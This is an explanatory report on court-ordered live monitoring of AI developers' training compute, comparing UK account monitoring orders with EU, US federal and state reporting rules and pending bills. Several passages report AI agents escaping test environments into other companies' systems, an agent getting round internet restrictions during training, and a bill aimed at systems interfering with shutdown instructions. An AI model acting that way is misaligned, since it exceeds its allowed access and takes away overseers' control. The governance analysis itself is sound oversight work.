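# Court-authorised real-time monitoring of AI developers' computing power

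## Monitoring orders, training compute and the case for live data

A monitoring order is a court order that requires a company to supply specified information as it arises, for a fixed period. Courts already make such orders against banks. No law in force appears to give courts the same power over the computing that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, although the European Union (EU) now attaches legal duties to the amount of computing used. Such an order for AI would probably need new legislation.

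Suppose police suspect that a furniture importer is laundering money through its current account. A detective applies to a judge, who orders the importer's bank to send the police details of every transaction on the account by noon each day for the next 90 days. None of those transactions has happened yet when the judge signs the order. The bank, which must supply the information, is the *respondent*. The importer is the *subject* and need not be told about the order. The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives UK judges this power for up to 90 days, and the *Terrorism Act 2000* contains a similar power.

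*What is an Account Monitoring Order?* (2026), by the law firm Gherson, describes the order as providing live information about the account. But according to the official *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 Explanatory Notes*, the information was normally expected to arrive as a bank statement. How current the data is depends on the delivery schedule set in the order. Delays matter a great deal when monitoring a large computing cluster, though they may matter little for a bank account.

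In the AI version, the subject is the developer whose computing is measured under the order, and the respondent may be that developer or another company.

### Neighbouring powers

A *reporting duty* is a standing legal duty to tell an authority about a training run or model, without an individual order. It applies to every company that meets the statutory description, whether or not it is suspected of wrongdoing, and no judge reviews each case. The company prepares the report itself and sends it by a deadline.

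A production order involves a judge, but it covers material for a past period. In a judgment published by The National Archives, investigators had grounds to suspect that £90,000 was recoverable property or intended for unlawful conduct. They sought an order requiring Barclays to produce statements and ledgers for one account from 1 February to 4 April 2007. A bank that hands over such records has nothing further to do under the order. An authority could imitate monitoring by seeking a new production order every week, but it would have to make a new application each time and would always learn about events afterwards. The *Explanatory Notes* suggest that a judge might want to be satisfied that an order lasting over time is necessary when a one-off production order is also available.

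In an inspection, officials visit the site. UK judges can, for instance, order that investigators be allowed into a building to reach material in a particular office. Inspectors at a data centre could count the racks and check serial numbers to learn the state of the site on that day. Under a monitoring order, the respondent collects the information and delivers it without a visit from officials.

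Interception means capturing the content of communications on their way from one person to another, as in a telephone tap. A compute monitoring order would cover how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, but not the questions users type into a chatbot, the developer's code or the training data. It would need careful drafting, because an order for "all network traffic" from a cluster could capture users' messages, and a court would then have good reason to treat it as interception.

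### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training a model takes a vast number of small calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a recommendation to raise that figure to 10^26. He also explains that compute appeals to regulators because training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. However, the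 threshold is fixed, while the training compute of frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months.

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities as training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers do not have to count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments, or calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. A raw reading from the chips will therefore differ from the legal quantity and will have to be adjusted.

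The guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from), so a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, speed and utilisation. The hardware method is more useful for a monitoring order because the developer may be the only company that knows the parameter and token counts, whereas whoever runs the data centre can count chips and hours.

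### Owners and renters

Frontier training runs take place in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that these data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent from a *compute provider*, a company that owns data-centre hardware and rents it to others. Some leading developers run their own data centres. Both arrangements appear near the top of the research group Epoch AI's list of large sites, which gives the owner and user of each. Meta owns the Prometheus site and is its only listed user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, and its listed user is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

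This difference determines whom a judge can usefully order. At Prometheus, Meta would be both the respondent to the order and the subject of the monitoring. It would know about the order from the first day, even if the order had a secrecy clause, and it would be measuring itself. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing, and a feed that the subject operates has some of the same weakness.

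A judge could order Amazon to supply readings about Anthropic's computing use at New Carlisle, and Anthropic need not know. Amazon would be in the bank's position and Anthropic in the furniture importer's. A draft of the UK government's *Code of Practice Issued Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* explains that officers usually apply without notifying the person under investigation because a warned suspect might move the material, but they should normally tell the bank that they intend to apply. A warned developer could likewise move a training run to another provider or split it up.

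According to Heim and colleagues, a provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think this is probably enough to recognise certain kinds of work, including training a frontier model, and to estimate the compute used. Establishing what data a model was trained on would also require access to the customer's code and data.

Data centre arrangements can involve more than a landlord and a tenant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at the site in Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe did the construction, Oracle owns the hardware, and the workloads are OpenAI's. An applicant would have to find out which company keeps the usage records before going to court. At Colossus 2, the owner, SpaceXAI, develops AI models itself, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the other users. If a court ordered monitoring of Anthropic's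 computing there, SpaceXAI would learn that the authorities were investigating a rival.

A subject can also rent computing power from several companies. Epoch AI lists Anthropic at sites owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack. Each provider's billing records cover only its own business, as Ansari notes, and miss any computing on the developer's own premises. One order would then reveal only part of a training run. To know whether the total had crossed a threshold, an authority would need several orders and a way to add up the results.

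### How long a run takes to reach a threshold

The European Commission's hardware method is the formula C = N × L × H × U. C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. To find how long a run needs to reach a threshold, put the threshold in place of C, solve for L, and divide by the 86,400 seconds in a day:

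days = threshold / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

One example is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The Commission's worked example gives an H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Utilisation is harder to estimate because chips lose time waiting for data, other chips and repairs. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. A figure of 40% is somewhat more cautious but is also an assumption.

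At 40%, the cluster performs 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second. That is 3.42 × 10^24 FLOP per day, so the cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29.

The H100 is no longer the chip that matters most. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts still use it as a unit, however, and one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts that site at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. The same sum gives these results:

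| Chips on the run | Utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 40% | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 50% | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| All of Abilene | 40% | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| A tenth of Abilene | 40% | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The Abilene rows describe hypothetical training runs. Site capacities are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a whole data centre is not necessarily devoted to a single run, so a run could take longer than the table shows. Training in 8-bit could instead halve the times, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

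The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which leaves a wide range of possible dates for crossing a threshold. At the daily rate of the 100,000-chip cluster, a run could cross 10^26 anywhere between about day 23 and day 42. Live readings would narrow that range by replacing assumed chip numbers and utilisation with recorded ones. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. A running total under a monitoring order would work the same way.

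A 90-day order is long enough to cover any run in the table, but the interval between deliveries is a tighter constraint. With weekly deliveries, an authority watching the 100,000-chip cluster from the start would have four readings before the run passed 10^26 FLOP. If the whole of Abilene worked on one run, the first weekly reading would arrive days after the run passed that threshold. The order would also have to be in place before the run began, or very soon after, which leaves little time for an investigation and a court hearing.

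### What live data adds and what it costs

The main benefit of live data is more time to act. EU law gives developers up to two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or once they expect it to. In two weeks, the whole Abilene site, at 40% utilisation, would perform nearly fifty times that much computation.

That comparison slightly overstates the value of live data. A developer that plans its training run properly knows in advance that it will cross the threshold and should report early. If it does, daily readings give the authority little new information. They are most useful when a developer has badly underestimated its run or is hiding it. This is a reason to prefer evidence-based orders against particular developers to a permanent feed from all of them. A monitoring order also doesn't stop a run, so early warning is useful only if the authority has another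 power it can use quickly. The Commission, for example, has been able since August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, require risk-reducing measures and impose fines.

Live data also leaves fewer gaps than a later report, which may contain a single total worked out by the developer. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check. Dated readings from a compute provider could be compared with the developer's total, and would also show pauses, sudden additions of chips and runs that the developer abandoned and never mentioned. Observation from outside is a poor substitute. Satellite images can reveal a site's cooling equipment and so its approximate power, but TechSpot quotes Epoch AI as admitting that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who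 uses it".

Live monitoring is also intrusive. A daily record of computing use reveals when a developer starts a large run, how big it is and when it falters, all of which competitors and investors would like to know. Heim and colleagues, who favour a larger role for compute providers, call balancing confidentiality against risk reduction a critical challenge. Compliance also costs the respondent money. Under the UK government's draft code, officers should not normally seek an account monitoring order unless it may uncover more money than the bank will spend on complying. Compute monitoring has no equivalent test, because the harm that an authority hopes to prevent has no agreed monetary value.

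A feed also creates security risks, though the argument for this rests on reasoning because no compute monitoring order exists to learn from. It adds a store of sensitive data at the authority and a new connection out of the data centre. Anyone who broke into the store would learn where and when a valuable model was being trained, and any monitoring software inside the cluster would give a thief another way to reach the model itself. A single total that the provider exports once a day would expose much less, but for a run on the whole of Abilene it would arrive after the run had passed 10^25 FLOP.

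## Checking what compute reporting laws already provide

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer or its compute provider to report computing use during a training run. The EU requires developers to give notice when a model reaches a compute threshold, or when they learn that it will. California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to determine which developers they regulate, but mainly ask those developers for information about safety. In 2024, the US federal government planned to require regular reports on large training runs, but the plan lost its main legal basis when a new president took office.

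### The US federal plan of 2023 and 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information, on an ongoing basis, from companies developing or planning to develop *dual-use foundation models*. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security. The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

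The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to judge whether US industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power before writing any rule. According to its Federal Register notice (2024), it sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

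Three days later Commerce proposed a rule for compute providers. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, explains that a US provider would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities that could help malicious cyber activity. The report would have disclosed the training run's existence and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. This is the only scheme in this group that put the reporting duty on the company renting out the chips, much as an account monitoring order puts it on the bank. But it left out domestic customers, and most of the required information concerned the customer's identity. The number of chips and hours used doesn't show whether the finished model can write malware, and Lu points out that the draft did not explain who would judge a model's capabilities, or how.

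BIS published its own proposal on 11 September 2024. A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

The notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover current and planned training, the security of the training process, ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests. BIS could also have asked about compute used to date, but the proposal did not require it to. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for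 seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms that can afford such clusters. The proposed section set no penalty of its own.

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. Lu still called the January 2024 proposal a draft in autumn 2025. The AGORA policy database's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the September proposal as not finalised, but it is based on a copy from November 2024. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew either proposal. Part of the January proposal may still have a legal basis, because it also drew on an order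 from Trump's first term. But the duty to report training runs came from Biden's order and probably lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order.

### The EU's notification duty and the Commission's new powers

Of the rules in this group now in force, only the EU's requires developers to report reaching a compute threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and does not have to send a new notice each time the total grows. Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing used in training, but they only have to provide it on request to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

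Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Mondaq article mentions no question about the amount of computing.

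Events that autumn showed how much a regulator can miss when it relies on companies' reports. Several AI agents had escaped from test environments and reached other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The comparison with compute reporting is imperfect, because a developer is more likely to notice a month-long training run than a stray agent, but in both cases a reporting requirement gives the regulator only what the company has noticed and reported.

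### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their design. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which are those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its main requirements are that developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Developers must send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Civil penalties can reach $1 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the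 governor had vetoed a year earlier.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the Act, and large developers can already register with it.

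The text of the Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828, comes close to regulating training runs directly. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, as well as the original run. It also treats a company as a frontier developer once the company has *started* training a model and intends to use that much computing. A developer can therefore come under the Act on the first day of a run. Yet the Act does not require it to tell anyone that the run has begun. The reports it does require are these:

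- **Disclosure statement.** A large developer gives DIGIT its identity, owners and contacts, and renews the statement every two years or when the details change. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
- **Transparency report.** Any frontier developer publishes one by the time it releases a model. It covers matters such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments.
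- **Internal-use summary.** A large developer sends DIGIT a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months.
- **Incident report.** Any frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

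None of these has to state how much computing power the developer used. Crossing the threshold is also not a critical safety incident, because the definition requires actual harm or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, keep it in-house and have no incident to report if nothing went wrong.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold almost nothing could rent a cluster and train a model past 10^26 operations without having to give DIGIT a disclosure statement or a quarterly summary. Unless there was an incident, the first document it had to produce would be the transparency report at release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause refers only to large frontier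 developers.

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that large developers must send regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency. They must also report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties match New York's.

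The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later, and legal commentators disagree about which. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the whistleblower rules. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028 for both those rules and incident reporting. A developer should check the enacted text before relying on either date.

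Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor could review computing records if the framework sets limits or triggers based on compute, but the audit does not measure the training run.

### Which reports could arrive after the run

Suppose a developer decides on the morning of 16 January 2027 to do a run of 10^26 FLOP, starts it that day, and does not realise that it will pass 10^25 FLOP until it does. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 on 18 January and finish on 14 February. The whole Abilene site would pass 10^25 within hours and finish on 18 January. The table shows when the first scheduled report would be due if the September 2024 proposal had become law.

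| Rule | First scheduled report due | 100,000 H100s | All of Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 proposal | 15 April | 60 days after the run ends | 87 days after |
| EU AI Act | Two weeks after the model reaches 10^25 | 13 days before the run ends | 12 days after |
| RAISE Act | 30 April, for the quarterly risk summary | 75 days after the run ends | 102 days after |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | No date tied to the run | Could be after | Could be after |

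The New York date comes from guidance, described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, that gives large developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to submit the summary. The summary would cover the risks of using models internally and might not mention the run. Under the September 2024 proposal, BIS would still have had to send its questions after the April email and wait up to 30 days for answers.

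These are deliberately bad cases. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies plan frontier runs well ahead and that the most capable systems take months to train. A developer that planned this run in December would have had to notify the Commission before it began, and the September 2024 proposal would have required the developer to list the run in the 15 January notice. Both rules therefore work reasonably well when honest developers plan their runs in advance.

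Planning ahead does little to speed up reports under the state laws, which tie reporting to a model's release, an incident or the calendar. A developer may finish training months before it releases anything. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is short compared with a 29-day training run, but the 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

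### Demanding repeated information under existing powers

At least on paper, an authority could achieve part of what live monitoring would offer without new legislation, and the Commission has the clearest route. According to Mondaq's account of Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require documentation and any other information needed to show compliance with the duties on general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. If the information provided is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

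Mondaq mentions no limit on the number of requests, and the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November 2026, ten weeks after its first requests to the largest developers. It could try asking a developer for its compute total every week, but it would have to justify each request, and each answer would describe computing that had already happened, as with weekly production orders against a bank. It is less certain whether one request could cover 90 days of figures that do not yet exist. The developer would also know about the inquiry and supply its own numbers.

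New York's RAISE Act allows DIGIT to make rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. DIGIT could plausibly use this power to create a new requirement that developers report compute figures monthly during training. Extending the requirement to compute providers would be harder to defend, since the Act's duties fall on developers. DIGIT cannot speed up the existing quarterly summaries under the clause that permits a different schedule, because the developer has to ask for the change.

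The Defense Production Act reaches further than either. Its information power, as BIS quotes it, applies to "any person" and extends to reports, records and inspections of premises, so it would cover Amazon or Oracle as well as Anthropic or OpenAI. The president can use it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the survey of January 2024 showed that Commerce could question developers before making a rule. A monthly survey of large training runs would go only slightly further. However, any demand has to serve the Act's purposes, which concern national defence and the industries that support it. Congress also grants many of the Act's powers for fixed periods, so officials would first have to confirm that this one was still in force.

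All three powers let the authority make a demand without first getting a judge's approval. They could therefore be quicker to use than a monitoring order, but the company would lose the prior judicial check that a bank has in an account monitoring case. The company could still challenge a demand afterwards, possibly on constitutional grounds in the United States.

### What each regime would miss

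An authority trying to follow a run most needs to know whether an undeclared run exists, how much computing a run has used so far, and whether anyone other than the developer has measured that figure. The federal plan would have helped a little with undeclared runs, because a list of large clusters shows who has the capacity for one. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer hasn't notified it, but it has to find out about the model first.

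Outside scrutiny is growing, but it concerns safety more than compute. Illinois has its audits, and New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Neither arrangement provides for regular readings from a data centre.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Undeclared runs | Running total during training | Independently measured compute |
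|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and the September 2024 proposal (apparently never final) | Missed, though cluster reports would have shown who had the capacity | Not required; BIS could have asked after a quarterly notice | None |
| January 2024 proposal (apparently never final) | Domestic customers missed; foreign ones reported if the provider recognised the run | Not required | Provider reports the run, with no compute figure among the listed details |
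| EU AI Act (in force) | Missed until the Commission learns of the model another way | Available only if the Commission asks | None routinely; evaluations examine the model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Missed until release, an incident or a risk summary that mentions the model | Not required | None |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | As in California, though registration identifies large developers | Not required unless DIGIT adds a rule | None |
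| Illinois SB 315 (in force from 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028) | As in California, though disclosure statements identify large developers | Not required | None routinely; audits check the safety framework |

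## Comparing the monitoring that governments and developers have proposed

None of the main US proposals would have a judge approve the collection of live computing data. Several would give outsiders more access to AI developers, but they rely on private assessors, government departments or the developers' own consent. The useful points of comparison with a monitoring order are whether each proposal supplies data continuously, who receives the data, whether a judge or other independent body approves the collection, and what limits apply.

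### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of these proposals on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws.

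The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by both revenue and spending. A large frontier developer is one that, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded start-up with almost no sales would avoid the heavier duties, because a company has to meet both tests.

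Only very large developers would face anything close to continuous monitoring. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, for "ongoing assessment" of its safety measures. The verifier could ask for any records, staff or systems it reasonably needed. It would report to Commerce and the developer at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

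A verifier could plausibly use this power to ask for daily chip counts, but the bill doesn't require it to. The verifier would also have to get the counts from the developer, because the bill gives it no right to demand records from a compute provider such as Oracle. Commerce could request the material behind a report, but would first need a reason. If a verifier reported on 1 January and noticed nothing alarming afterwards, its next report might not reach Commerce until the end of June, more than four months after either of the January training runs described earlier would have finished.

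The developer being assessed would pay the verifier's fees, which is an obvious weakness. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to Commerce, but it requires Commerce to provide for revoking a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, which gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful. Developers could impose narrow confidentiality rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any that materially limited its work. The scheme would also start slowly, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers could then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to begin their assessments.

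The Secretary could also order a developer to suspend training. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A bank account monitoring order gets more judicial scrutiny in advance than these suspension orders would, even though it does not stop any transactions.

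Two other clauses matter to anyone drafting a compute monitoring law. The first would make these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict or attach conditions to a model's development because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that only required computing to be measured would probably fall outside this clause. An order that allowed training to continue only while readings arrived might fall within it, unless the new law expressly referred to the clause. The second clause would stop states from imposing new disclosure duties on AI developers in matters of catastrophic risk. It could therefore invalidate a state law that made developers supply compute readings, although a law aimed at companies that only rent out chips might survive.

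The second clause may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also widen the incident-reporting rules and add disclosure and audit duties for developers on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The reported additions do not include a compute feed.

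### Shutdown orders and a ban on superintelligence

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would involve the government more directly with the hardware. It would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

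The company would then have to preserve the system's weights and *telemetry*, which usually means automatic hardware readings such as power draw, memory use and temperature. DHS would check that the company had obeyed "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Officials might receive live hardware readings, but only after an incident and only to confirm that something had stopped. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but neither step requires a judge to approve the order first.

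The bill applies to systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold depends on the price. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone measuring a run against this threshold would therefore need a current price as well as a chip count. The bill covers a company only if it also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer's first large model would therefore be outside the law while still in training, unless DHS used its power to change the definitions.

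*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, proposes much stronger controls. It would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

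The new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle". The sponsors' one-page summary gives no method for doing this and no role for a judge. Compute readings would help enforce the pause, because a large training run is hard to hide from whoever owns the chips. They would be much less useful for enforcing the permanent ban, which depends on what a system can do.

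Two less prominent bills make monitoring an explicit aim. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes one that would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI systems. The bill would apply only to developers that take part in government testing, which would remain voluntary.

The other is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress empirical data on which to base regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the programme must also produce a plan with proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs. This bill comes closest of all these to a compute feed, but it would only require officials to propose one.

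### Chips, rented computing and customer identity

Export controls cover chips and, increasingly, who rents them. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The rule is aimed at access to chips, whereas a monitoring order would measure how much computing a known user did with them.

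Congress may add further controls through the annual defence bill. In November lawmakers were circulating language from several chip bills, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported including chip restrictions. One of those bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Nvidia has said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

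Location checks could supply data continuously, but the data would be of limited use for measuring training. A hundred thousand chips could be in the expected building whether they were idle, serving chatbot users or training a new model. An authority could still use their location to identify which company to name in a court application.

A related idea is to make compute providers identify their large customers, much as banks identify theirs. The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required this for foreign customers. A bill in the previous US Congress would have created an AI safety review office, and one section of it covered oversight of frontier models, chips and rented computing.

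Identifying customers would produce a register rather than real-time data, but the register would show an authority which providers to seek court orders against. The authority might not otherwise know all of them, because a developer may rent from several companies, as Anthropic does. Providers would have to find out who really controlled each account, however, because a developer that wanted to hide a run could rent chips through several shell companies.

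### Voluntary schemes and OpenAI's pauses

In July, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to MeriTalk, the statement asked for government support for an international effort to manage increasingly automated AI development through technical and governance mechanisms. It does not itself set up any monitoring.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the more specific proposal that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed itself to doing this. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could learn things that chip readings would not reveal, such as what a new model can do or why a run stopped. But the company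 decides whether to let the evaluator in, and it could later withdraw access unless a law required it to keep its promise.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could examine computing records, but the reported commitments do not include supplying them regularly.

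OpenAI's training pauses are a good test of what an outsider could check under these arrangements. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI models and tools. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

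OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent got round internet restrictions during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

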